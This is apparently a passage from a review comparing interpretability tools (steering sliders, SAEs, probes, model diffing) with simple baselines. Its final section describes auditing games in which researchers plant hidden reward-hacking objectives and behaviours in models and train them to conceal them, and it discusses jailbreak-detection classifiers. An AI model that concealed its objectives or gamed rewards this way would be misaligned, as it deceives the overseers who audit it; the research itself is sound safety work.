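A model may not use a bias planted in its data, so the researchers changed one attribute at a time and recorded how often the classifier's answer flipped. Moving the legs flipped 41.7% of answers, changing the colour 7.1% and changing the block shape 3.9%. Changing the background flipped 2.6%, but in no consistent direction. The researchers used these measurements as the correct answers when scoring participants.

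The baseline was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, ranging from those the classifier confidently labelled Peekies to those it confidently labelled Stretchies. This is a black-box method, unlike the search for strongly activating photographs. The researchers compared it with two tools that used the network's internals. One grouped pictures by "concepts" found in the network's activations and highlighted the relevant regions. The other used counterfactuals, which are pictures altered to change the classifier's answer.

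The counterfactuals depended on a network that can run backwards. The classifier turns a picture into a list of features z and computes its output as f = w·z + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Adding αw to the features changes the output by α(w·w). The researchers then ran the network backwards to turn the new features into a picture. Each row of the display showed an animal changing gradually from one class towards the other.

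In the main study of 240 people, each participant saw only one type of display. The grid group did better than the concepts group. The counterfactuals group did about as well as the grid group overall, though it judged some attributes more accurately. The task left room for a better tool to stand out, since 50 people in a preliminary study had struggled to find both biases with the grid.

The result for concepts is harder to interpret. The concepts that Sixt and colleagues showed correlated only weakly with the classifier's output (r between 0.21 and 0.34). The researchers also redesigned the grid several times but stayed close to an earlier paper's way of displaying concepts. A fair comparison requires tuning the tool as much as the baseline, and concepts might have performed as well as the grid with a better display.

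The researchers could change an animal's colour, leave everything else alone and see how the classifier responded. This was the strongest alternative, but participants couldn't use it. Making such changes to ordinary photographs would be difficult. But the developer with a slanted assistant can swap one politician's name for another in seconds. This is a routine black-box test for her, so there is little reason to leave it out of a study of tools for language models.

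### Steering sliders against a chat box

In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) tested whether activation steering makes text easier to revise. Their program, also called DimSteer, first writes 30 drafts in response to a user's request and averages the model's layer-21 activations over each draft. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, then yields up to three directions. A second language model compares drafts from the two ends of each direction and gives the direction a short label such as "Formality" or "Vividness".

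The user sees one slider per direction. Moving the sliders changes each activation h to

h′ = h + ‖h‖(α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …)

where ‖h‖ is the length of h, each v is a direction of length one, and each α is the position of a slider between −1.5 and 1.5. At zero the draft stays as it was. If no slider covers the change a user has in mind, she can type in a label and the program builds a new slider for it.

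Sixteen people used both the sliders and a plain chat box in which they typed the changes they wanted. They revised five drafts with each interface, including a description of a thunderstorm, a message congratulating a team and a piece of their own choice. Half of the participants used the chat box first. Both interfaces ran on Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and had the same generation settings and option to highlight changes between drafts.

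Mallavarapu and Gu used the same model for the sliders and the prompts, which is a strength of their study. Steering needs access to activations, so they could not have added it to a closed commercial chatbot. If they had compared sliders on a small open model with prompts to a commercial one, readers could not have separated the effect of the interface from the effect of the model. Each participant used both interfaces, so differences in writing skill between people also matter less.

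| Measure | Chat box | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Median mental demand (1–7) | 5 | 2 |
| Median effort (1–7) | 6 | 2 |
| Median frustration (1–7) | 5 | 2 |
| Mean time per task | 5.72 min | 3.22 min |
| Median revisions per task | 3.5 requests | 4.5 slider changes |
| Median perceived success (1–7) | 6 | 6 |
| People who preferred it overall | 5 | 11 |
| People who would choose it for their own writing | 8 | 8 |

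All 16 people found the sliders less mentally demanding and worked faster with them. They made slightly more revisions but spent much less time on each, roughly 0.7 minutes instead of 1.6. Neither perceived success (p = .513) nor overall preference (p = .21) differed reliably.

With so few people, these last two results are weak evidence that the interfaces are equally good. A split in preference has to reach 13 to 3 to be significant at the 5% level. If 70% of all such users preferred the sliders, a study of this size would detect that preference only about a quarter of the time.

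The most interesting finding is that everybody agreed the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, but 15 of 16 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt. One participant who wanted the storm to feel more uncomfortable liked a slider labelled "Dissonance", which they "couldn't think of how to describe". But people can misjudge what they would have thought of. Participants wrote down their intended changes before they saw any labels, so a count of how often the labels suggested something not already written down would have been better evidence. Mallavarapu and Gu give examples from these statements but no such count.

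### What the slider study leaves open

DimSteer accepts typed instructions as well as slider movements, but the researchers told participants to rely on the sliders in the slider condition, to isolate their effect. The study therefore tests replacing typed instructions with sliders, whereas a company would presumably add sliders to a chatbot and keep the chat box. Several participants asked for both. The benefit of adding sliders could be larger than the difference in the table, since people could type whatever the sliders didn't cover, or smaller, since they would have one more choice to make.

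The study also didn't test sliders driven by prompts, where moving a "Formality" slider could send the model an instruction to make the text much more formal, without changing its activations. Mallavarapu and Gu mention several such missing baselines, with labels chosen by a designer, typed by the user or suggested by a language model. They accept that they can't say how much of the benefit comes from discovering the directions automatically and how much from having sliders. An even simpler baseline would be a printed list of suggestions next to the chat box. People with the chat box had to think of a change and put it into words, and a list might have saved them much of that effort, as the sliders did.

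Two smaller comparisons address whether the activations were needed to find good labels. In one, eight more people saw DimSteer's labels next to labels from GPT-5.6-luna, a commercial chat model that had received only the writing task, and chose DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 cases. When judged individually, the labels from the two sources were about equally useful (81% against 84%), but DimSteer's were more often both useful and unexpected (28 of 96 judgements against 16). Nobody moved a slider or read a revised text, and with eight people the result is suggestive at most.

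The other comparison comes from earlier work by the same two researchers. They collected changes that people wanted to make to drafts and checked how many of the discovered directions matched one. The share was 72.8% for directions found in activations and 38.4% for directions found by the same kind of analysis on the text alone. This is better evidence that activations contribute something. But a developer who wanted suggestions without using activations would more likely ask a capable chat model than run this analysis on text.

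Whether steering changes a text as well as a prompt would is a separate question. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared the two without users and found that the better method depends on the type of behaviour.

Apart from times and action counts, the DimSteer study's outcomes are participants' own ratings, which can mislead for the reasons given in the previous section. Participants also knew which interface was new, a problem that placebo interfaces can reduce. Nobody else judged the texts, and Mallavarapu and Gu leave a blinded evaluation of text quality to future work, so the 2.5 minutes saved per task may have come with better texts, worse texts or no change in quality.

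One of the tasks was to write an urgent message asking colleagues to join a call and fix a crashed system. That message should be judged by whether colleagues understand it, while the writer's own satisfaction may be enough for a description of a thunderstorm written for pleasure. An outside judge could also have checked whether the sliders changed only what their labels described, since participants were lukewarm on this, with a median rating of 4.5 out of 7. For example, making the message more urgent might also remove the link to the call, and a hurried writer could miss the change.

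The matched model also has a drawback. With four billion parameters, it may well have been much weaker than the AI tools that thirteen of the participants used every day for writing or editing. A stronger model might need fewer requests to get a draft right, which would shrink the sliders' advantage. The study shows that sliders made revision feel easier on this model, but a writer deciding whether to give up her usual chatbot would need a second comparison, with that chatbot as the baseline.

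Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, also compared steering with prompting, this time for everyday planning such as choosing a restaurant. Fourteen people tried a prompting-only chatbot and three that used steering. In the first steering chatbot, users moved a slider, for example from "budget" to "luxury". In the second, they picked the answers they liked best before the conversation began. The third inferred their preferences in the background from how they reacted. Bo and colleagues call the study exploratory and conclude that steering has the potential to match people's preferences better than prompting alone.

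Besides asking for opinions, they measured how strongly an answer expressed a preference by calculating how similar its text was to online reviews of, say, cheap and expensive places. This measure doesn't depend on a user's mood, but it shows how far an answer leans towards luxury, not whether the user would enjoy the dinner.

Bo and colleagues describe their prompting-only chatbot as "unscaffolded", meaning it gave people no help in working out or expressing what they wanted. The steering versions both gave this help and changed the activations, so the study can't separate their effects. A chatbot that first asked how much the user wanted to spend, then added the reply to the prompt, would have been a simple and much stronger baseline.

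### Two interactive tools for beginners

Some of the benefit in the DimSteer study may have come simply from having something to drag. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) dealt with a similar problem in their *PatchLens* study by giving both groups an interactive tool. PatchLens is a website that teaches non-experts how language models produce text by letting them try two research methods. The *logit lens* turns the activations at each layer into the words they are closest to, as if the model had to answer at that point. *Activation patching* copies an activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. For example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but answers "Paris" after a user drags in an activation from a similar prompt about the Eiffel Tower.

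The comparison group used Transformer Explainer, a website that shows the components of GPT-2, a small older model, as the model runs. In earlier research, its users answered more questions correctly than people who read blog posts or watched videos. If Lincroft and colleagues had compared PatchLens with a blog post, any gain might have come from interactivity alone. That is much less likely with Transformer Explainer as the baseline, but the tools still differ in more than their content, since PatchLens comes with a guided lesson of nine units and 18 ready-made prompts, and it runs far larger models.

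The researchers recruited people online who had no formal background in AI and randomly assigned them to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer. The analysis covers 61 participants, 32 in the PatchLens group and 29 in the Transformer Explainer group. After using their tool, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions on how language models work.

PatchLens users answered 7.44 questions correctly on average, and Transformer Explainer users answered 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. Lincroft and colleagues reasonably call this inconclusive, though the interval rules out any sizeable advantage for PatchLens. One question relied on the term "weights", which Transformer Explainer introduces and the PatchLens lesson does not. Without that question, the gap shrinks to 0.91 out of 12. Participants took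 no test beforehand, so the scores don't show how much either group learned.

After the test, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they could explain each of nine topics. PatchLens users rated themselves slightly higher on average than Transformer Explainer users (3.45 against 3.30), although they had answered fewer questions correctly (57% against 67%). Lincroft and colleagues converted the ratings to the same scale as the test scores and found that PatchLens users had overrated themselves by 4.8 percentage points, while Transformer Explainer users had underrated themselves by 10.5.

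This is weaker evidence than it seems that PatchLens makes people overconfident. The conversion arbitrarily treats a rating of 3 as a claim to know half the answers, and about three-quarters of the 15-point contrast comes from the difference in test scores, which might itself be due to chance. In both groups, people who rated themselves higher also tended to score higher (correlations of 0.44 and 0.52), a better result than for some of the ratings in the previous section. It is unclear whether individuals could tell which topics they had understood, partly because 15 of them gave all nine topics the same rating.

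The two groups differed far more in how they used the tools than in what they knew afterwards. Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Both tools accept any text, but PatchLens shows nothing until someone runs a prompt, and its lesson suggests prompts for people to write themselves. Many of the new prompts followed patterns from the lesson, so the lesson may explain more of the difference than the view of the activations does.

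PatchLens users also reported lower mental demand, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8 for Transformer Explainer users (p = .009). They complained more about the controls, while Transformer Explainer users complained more about technical terms. A study that measured only effort would have counted the lower mental demand as a success for PatchLens, but the test scores make it much less impressive. The DimSteer study also found a drop in mental demand, but it has no comparable test scores.

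The study lacks a baseline group that takes the PatchLens lesson without the activations. This third group could have followed the same nine units with an ordinary prompt box and a list of the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. In one unit, the model completes a sentence about the user's favourite colour, which the user claims to have mentioned earlier. A learner can see from the answer that the model has no information about the user beyond the prompt. Most of the other topics, such as the fact that a model produces text one piece at a time or that it can be confident and wrong, need at most the list of probabilities. If this group had scored as well as the PatchLens users, the grid of activations would have added nothing that the test could measure.

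## Benchmarks against prompting and simple classifiers

Adding the missing baseline group to the PatchLens study would have required recruiting about thirty more people. In a benchmark without human users, an extra baseline requires only more computing time, so researchers can compare a tool with many alternatives on hundreds of tasks. But they have to assume that an automatic score reflects what a user would want.

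### Steering and detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared activation steering with prompting and *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on examples of the desired behaviour. It used two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and took 500 concepts for each of two layers per model from a public list of SAE feature labels. The paper's running example of a concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. Each concept had 144 training texts. A language model wrote half of them to include the concept, and the other half were ordinary answers without it.

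In *concept detection*, each method scores new texts for how strongly they contain the concept. To make the task harder, some texts use a related word in a different sense. The metric is AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

In *steering*, the model follows ordinary instructions while the method tries to bring the concept into its answers. A language model acting as judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how well it follows the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean

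3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which is 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the question therefore scores nothing. This matters because stronger steering makes models worse at following instructions. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions, kept the best one and measured the score on five other instructions. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt about the concept, which went before the instruction.

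| Method | Detection (0.5–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

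LoReFT and LoRA are fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of added parameters. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means, a simpler method, subtracts the average activation without a concept from the average activation with it.

Prompting was the best steering method, and its lead was larger on the larger model. Its average score rose from 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect other steering methods to catch up with prompting as models improve.

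Good detection did not lead to good steering. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as any method, but its direction was nearly useless for adding them to a text. Using the training texts to choose the SAE feature greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. A developer with an accurate probe for political slant therefore can't assume that it can also be used to remove the slant.

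The detection scores provide little evidence about the value of using activations. Counting words scored 0.914, partly because texts written by a language model have tell-tale vocabulary. A language model that read the text and judged whether the concept was present scored 0.929, the best black-box result. The best detector that used model internals scored only 0.013 higher.

The benchmark favours SAEs in one way, since all its concepts are labels of SAE features. But an automated process wrote those labels, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to describe individual words and miss broader themes. They attribute at least part of the SAEs' poor performance to the labels. If a feature's label is wrong, steering with the feature can work perfectly and still score 0.

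### Two replies about choosing features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the choice of features was also to blame. Labels usually describe the texts that activate a feature, but a feature can detect a concept without making the model write about it. When they strongly amplified a feature that responds to the word "primary", the model kept repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Moderately amplifying a different feature produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

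Their remedy is an *output score*, which they calculate for each feature before steering. They first use the logit lens to list the 20 word pieces that the feature's direction promotes most. Then they amplify the feature while the model continues the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at whichever listed piece now ranks highest among the model's predictions. The score is the increase in

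(1 − r/V) · p

where r is that piece's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. This takes one run of the model per feature and no labelled examples. The table shows what happened on Gemma-2-9B when they discarded features with a score below 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
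| SAE features, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as published | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as published | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it appeared in their rerun before they applied the filter. They suggest that the rerun used different instructions or that the judge is unstable. Compared with the rerun, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The scores for the other methods come from the original paper, so whatever raised the rerun's scores may also explain some of the advantage over ReFT-r1 at layer 31.

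Discarding a feature also removes its concept from the average, so the filtered SAE score covers only concepts with a suitable feature, while the published scores of the other methods cover all concepts. Filtering is reasonable for a tool like DimSteer, which can leave bad directions off its menu, but it is less helpful for a developer who needs to reduce political slant and finds that the relevant feature has failed the filter.

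A year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used human tags instead of labels written by a language model. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they found the tag that best matched the posts where the feature was active on a large share of the words. They discarded rare tags and features with low output scores, and tested only the 50 best matches.

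They also used sparser SAEs at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B, and set the feature to a fixed value, whereas Wu and colleagues had added to the activation. They present choosing a separate strength for each feature as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had already done this for each concept, with fewer strengths and instructions to choose from.

The claim in the text is more modest than the one in the full title, that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". With labels from several of the forums, SAE steering scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, and well above AxBench's scores for difference in means (at most 0.32) and linear probes (at most 0.11) on the same model. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that prompting still did better than SAE steering.

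Prompting was the only other method they tested on the new concepts, and its score rose as well. They suggest that the model understood the simpler labels better. LoRA might have improved for the same reason, so SAE steering's near-tie with LoRA's old score is weak evidence that it has caught up with fine-tuning.

Their better evidence concerns the labels. When they tested 100 random features with the original labels, SAE steering did about as badly as in AxBench. With the new labels, steering introduced the named concept into the text almost as reliably as prompting. Prompting still had the higher overall score, so steering must have lost points mainly on fluency or instruction-following. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful in research than in production.

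### Classifiers with and without SAEs

A classifier trained on activations could warn a developer when a user has harmful intentions or when an answer is slanted. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help people build such classifiers. They imagined a practitioner who tries five ordinary ways to train a classifier on activations, including logistic regression (a linear probe) and small neural networks. She keeps the one that does best on validation data and uses it on new test data. They then added SAE-based probes to her options and measured how much the test result changed. This method, which they call the "quiver of arrows" approach, directly measures the uplift from SAEs.

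An SAE probe is a linear classifier trained only on the SAE features whose average activity differs most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. Researchers hoped that a classifier limited to a few meaningful features would not fit accidental patterns in the data, which should help most when good data are scarce.

The evaluation used 113 datasets with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of them, and her average test result got slightly worse. An additional option can make results worse because validation data are limited, so the new method sometimes does best on them by luck and then does worse on the test data.

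SAE probes did not help on average in harder conditions either. Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training data to as few as two examples and made one class as rare as 5%. They also mislabelled up to half of the examples or changed the test data, for instance by translating the texts into another language. Validation data are a poor guide to the test when labels are wrong or the test data differ, so in those two cases they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. They had used test results to decide which SAEs to include, which should have favoured the SAE probes if anything.

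Readable SAE features can expose problems in a dataset, but the team found that simpler methods can too. A single feature revealed many wrong labels in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which seemed at first to show an advantage of SAEs. Looking at the texts that an ordinary probe scores highest can also expose such problems. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team write that promising results for SAEs had repeatedly misled them until they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

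Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a more practically important task. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise prompts with harmful intent, including those with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. They then tested the classifiers on different datasets with jailbreaks not seen in training. They also used harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to put a dangerous question into capital letters.

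Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect even on the new data. Probes that used a few SAE features were nearly perfect on data like the training set, but generalised less well. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They worried that their SAEs had seen too little chat data, so they trained the SAEs further on conversations, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The comparison is fairer than most because the researchers tuned the SAEs as well as the baseline.

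SAEs did help the team find flaws in the training data, a benefit the final scores don't show. While inspecting the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the team noticed one for question marks. Only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The team fixed this and similar flaws before training any probes, which helped the linear probes too. The post says this biases the comparison against SAEs, though the team thinks it could have found the flaws without them given more time. The team still decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority, citing these results and negative findings by other researchers.

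Linear probes also read activations, so both studies favour a simple internals-based tool over an elaborate one. They don't show what either kind would add to a monitor that reads only the conversation. A fair test would ask a capable language model to flag the harmful prompts in the same set, then measure how many more it catches at the same rate of false alarms when combined with an internals-based tool.

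### Finding differences between two models

A developer may also want to know what changed between two versions of her assistant. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for finding such changes. Both start from the two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts and produce hypotheses of the form "Model A does X more".

Both methods compare two models using only their outputs. In the baseline, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group. In the SAE method, a separate model with an SAE reads all the answers, so the activations come from this model rather than the two being compared. A language model then describes the features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's, and these descriptions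 become the hypotheses.

Kempf and colleagues judge hypotheses by generalisation, interestingness and level of abstraction. To measure generalisation, a language model judge checks each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. *Frequency* is the share of prompts on which the hypothesis applies to either model. *Accuracy* is the share of those prompts on which it is right about which model it applies to. An earlier measure combined the two by taking the difference between how often each model shows the behaviour. That measure gives the same score, 0.10, to a hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right as to one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time (0.55 − 0.45).

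*Interestingness* is how new or surprising the difference is. *Level of abstraction* is how specific or general the hypothesis is. Three language models rate both qualities from 1 to 5. A higher abstraction score isn't always better, because while a hypothesis about a single punctuation mark is too narrow, "Model A produces better responses" is too vague to act on.

In one comparison, the researchers had trained a model to give risky financial advice. Both methods detected the risky advice, although the SAE method's description was partly in terms of connecting words such as "as" and "or". Only the baseline detected that the trained model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens (word pieces) instead of 496. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found that the newer one used more tables. Only the SAE method explicitly identified an increase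 in mathematical notation, and a count confirmed that the share of answers containing it rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

Overall, the methods were about equal on accuracy, frequency and interestingness, and the baseline described differences more abstractly. Kempf and colleagues had improved the baseline and modified the SAE method. It makes sense for a developer who has neither to start with the baseline, since it doesn't require a model with a trained SAE. But the SAE method is better at spotting small differences in formatting and word choice, so running both could be worthwhile. The study doesn't measure how much adding one to the other helps.

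The comparison also included a model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method found this, because the assumption almost never showed in the model's answers to the 1,000 prompts. Kempf and colleagues say that access to the model's activations might plausibly have revealed it, but they also suggest choosing prompts with specific behaviours in mind, which might have revealed it too. The metrics don't penalise either method for missing it, because they only evaluate hypotheses that a method produces.

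### Interpretability scores as a stand-in for usefulness

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using synthetic data with known features, and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them. For real models, researchers often use an automated interpretability score instead. A language model writes a label for a feature, then uses the label to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. This is forward simulation with a language model in place of the human participant.

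Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with higher scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs of five types at six levels of sparsity on three models, then compared each SAE's average interpretability score with its steering score from the AxBench method. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's rank correlation. If there are no ties, this is

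τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked oppositely) / all pairs

where each pair consists of two SAEs. The correlation was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. This means that the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. A researcher who has no other information can use the score to choose between two SAEs, but should expect it to be wrong about a third of the time. The relationship also depended on sparsity. Among the sparsest SAEs the correlation was 0.54, while among the two least sparse groups it was slightly negative and not significant.

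Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. Some of the improvement may be due to luck, because they tried several groups of features and kept the best group for each SAE.

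According to the abstract, the correlation between interpretability and usefulness vanishes after this selection. The figure behind this claim is −0.069 (interval −0.202 to 0.067), which is the correlation across all 90 SAEs between interpretability and the *gain* from selection, the percentage by which selection raised each SAE's steering score. The earlier figure of 0.298 is the correlation between interpretability and the steering score itself, so the two figures aren't a before-and-after comparison.

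In an invented example, selection raises the steering score of a less interpretable SAE from 0.10 to 0.20 and that of a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.40. Both gain 100%, so interpretability doesn't predict the gain, yet the more interpretable SAE still scores twice as high. To find out whether the relationship disappears, Wang and colleagues would have to correlate interpretability with the steering scores after selection. They do show that a high interpretability score doesn't predict how much an SAE will benefit from more careful feature selection.

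### Young methods and mature baselines

Jørgensen and Hansen say that comparing SAEs with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train language models specifically to follow prompts but not to respond well to changes in their activations. A new method can also fail because of problems that are later fixed, and a harsh early verdict might stop people from looking for the fixes.

The history of AxBench gives this objection some support. The replies used SAEs from the same public collection as AxBench and got much higher steering scores, mostly by choosing or labelling features differently. The original result therefore depended partly on the labels. But the objection is less convincing for the simpler baselines. Difference in means needs only two averages and a subtraction, and researchers have put far more work into SAEs than into it or linear probes for language models.

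How much the objection matters depends on the claim. A developer trying to correct a slanted assistant needs the method that works best now, regardless of how long each method has been around. A paper that recommends SAEs for steering or monitoring should be judged by the same standard. But a scientist may want to know whether a feature influences what the model writes. Prompting can't answer that, so its better score is no reason to skip the steering experiment. Jørgensen and Hansen defend the use of SAEs in research on these grounds, arguing that the effect of steering can confirm that a feature's label describes more than a quirk of one dataset.

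Deciding which research to continue is harder. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, they should already make something new possible. Their standard was fairly lenient, since they would have been encouraged if SAEs had come close to a good baseline while working in a different way.

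In a reply to the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks questions the choice of test. He argues that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into meaningful features might not produce classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes, so the failure is little evidence about SAEs in particular. Smith and colleagues partly agree and write that they are now much less sure that an ideal SAE should have outperformed the probes. One of the team replied to Marks that if the justification for SAEs is practical, they should still be useful for important tasks, such as detecting harmful intent.

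Marks would look for tasks where people cannot get the data that a baseline needs. His example is a classifier that wrongly relies on gender. Without labelled examples that separate gender from what the classifier should predict, an ordinary probe can't distinguish the two, but a person can read the SAE features and switch off those about gender. On the dataset he had used, however, deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, so he is less confident that the approach will work on more complicated cases. He maintains only that interpretability could in principle solve this kind of problem, while almost no other technique could. Another commenter doubted that such cases would come up often if people put as much effort into creating suitable data as into interpretability.

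That disagreement is about future tasks, so current benchmarks can't settle it. Researchers can still use them to track whether a young method like steering is catching up with prompting, but only if they rerun the baselines each time, because prompting can improve too. Jørgensen and Hansen's new labels helped prompting as well as steering, and prompting also improved when Wu and colleagues moved from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one.

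## Auditing games with planted behaviours

For most benchmarks in the previous section, researchers specified what a method should detect or add to a text. A developer who audits a new model has no such specification. She has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and decide when to stop looking. If she finds nothing, she usually can't tell whether the model is fine or she has missed a problem.

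In an auditing game, researchers plant a problem in a model and investigators try to find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can score every investigation and compare investigators who have different tools. But the problem is artificial, and a tool that finds it may do worse on behaviours nobody planted.

### Four teams and an investigator agent

In a 2025 game, Marks and other researchers trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of *reward hacking*, which means seeking high scores in training in ways the developers didn't intend. Four human teams investigated the model, and *AuditBench* reports that three detected the objective.

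People can therefore win such a game, but four results provide little evidence about how often they would win or which tools they need. If every team had the same chance of success, three wins out of four would be compatible with any chance from 19% to 99%. The same teams can't play again, and Anthropic considers it almost impossible to recruit enough experts for a statistically meaningful result.

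In July 2025, Anthropic announced an investigator agent that plays the same auditing game by chatting with the model, searching its training data and using interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, a single run succeeded 13% of the time, and it often failed because the agent stuck to an early hypothesis. A language model can start each attempt with no memory of the last one, so Anthropic also ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

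If runs succeeded independently 13% of the time, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), and at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time. The second figure, from pooling many runs, is therefore no better than four independent runs would achieve with a perfect judge to pick the successful one. Either the runs tended to fail together or the agent lost some correct findings when it combined them.

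Both percentages may also be too high, because Anthropic used the game to develop the agent as well as to test it. Anthropic took measures against overfitting but accepts that the results may be unrepresentative.

### Searching the training data

Anthropic says that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. In one example, the agent used an interpretability tool to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then tested and confirmed the guess. But the announcement gives no success rates with either the interpretability tools or the data search removed, so it doesn't show how much each one adds.

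Removing one tool at a time can hide how much an agent relies on its tools. If the agent could win with either of two tools alone, removing just one would barely change its success rate, and each would look dispensable. Researchers would have to remove the tools separately and together to see that the agent needs at least one of them.

For a company that trained its own assistant, chat plus data search is the natural baseline. An outside auditor may have the model but not the data, as often happens with open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents NLA descriptions of activations and asked them to investigate the model from the 2025 game. These agents found the root cause of its behaviour more effectively than the baselines. They could also succeed without the training data, which earlier agents had needed, so the result is relevant to the outside auditor. A developer at the company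 would instead want to know how much the descriptions add once she has searched the data.

### 56 models and 13 sets of tools

A game with one model is a poor way to rank tools, because investigators may find the planted behaviour nearly always or almost never, whatever tools they have. *AuditBench* uses 56 models with 14 planted behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, show up in many conversations, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

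All the models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model, that the researchers trained to play an invented assistant called PRISM-4. They planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the other set on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which researchers had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

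When asked, the models trained on documents confessed to their planted behaviours on about 51% of prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%, according to the March 2026 blog post on *AuditBench*. The researchers therefore collected confessions, had a language model rewrite them to reveal nothing, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. A stronger form of this concealment training also penalised the original confessions. Two ways of planting and two strengths of concealment training give four versions of each behaviour.

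The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens, not counting tool outputs, and then listed ten guesses. A run succeeded if a language model judged that any of the guesses captured the planted behaviour. This criterion is generous because a developer who receives ten guesses still has to find out which one is right.

Every agent could chat with the model and set its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One configuration offered nothing else, and each of the other twelve added a single tool. Four were simple black-box tools:

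- *Prefilling* makes the model begin its answer with words the agent chooses.
- *User sampling* makes the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's.
- *Text completion* drops the chat format and has the model continue a piece of text.
- *Petri* is an automated auditing program. The agent could read the 50 most suspicious conversations that Petri had held with the model.

Three more tools were *scaffolded* versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion. In these, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, following any hint from the agent, and the agent received all the results.

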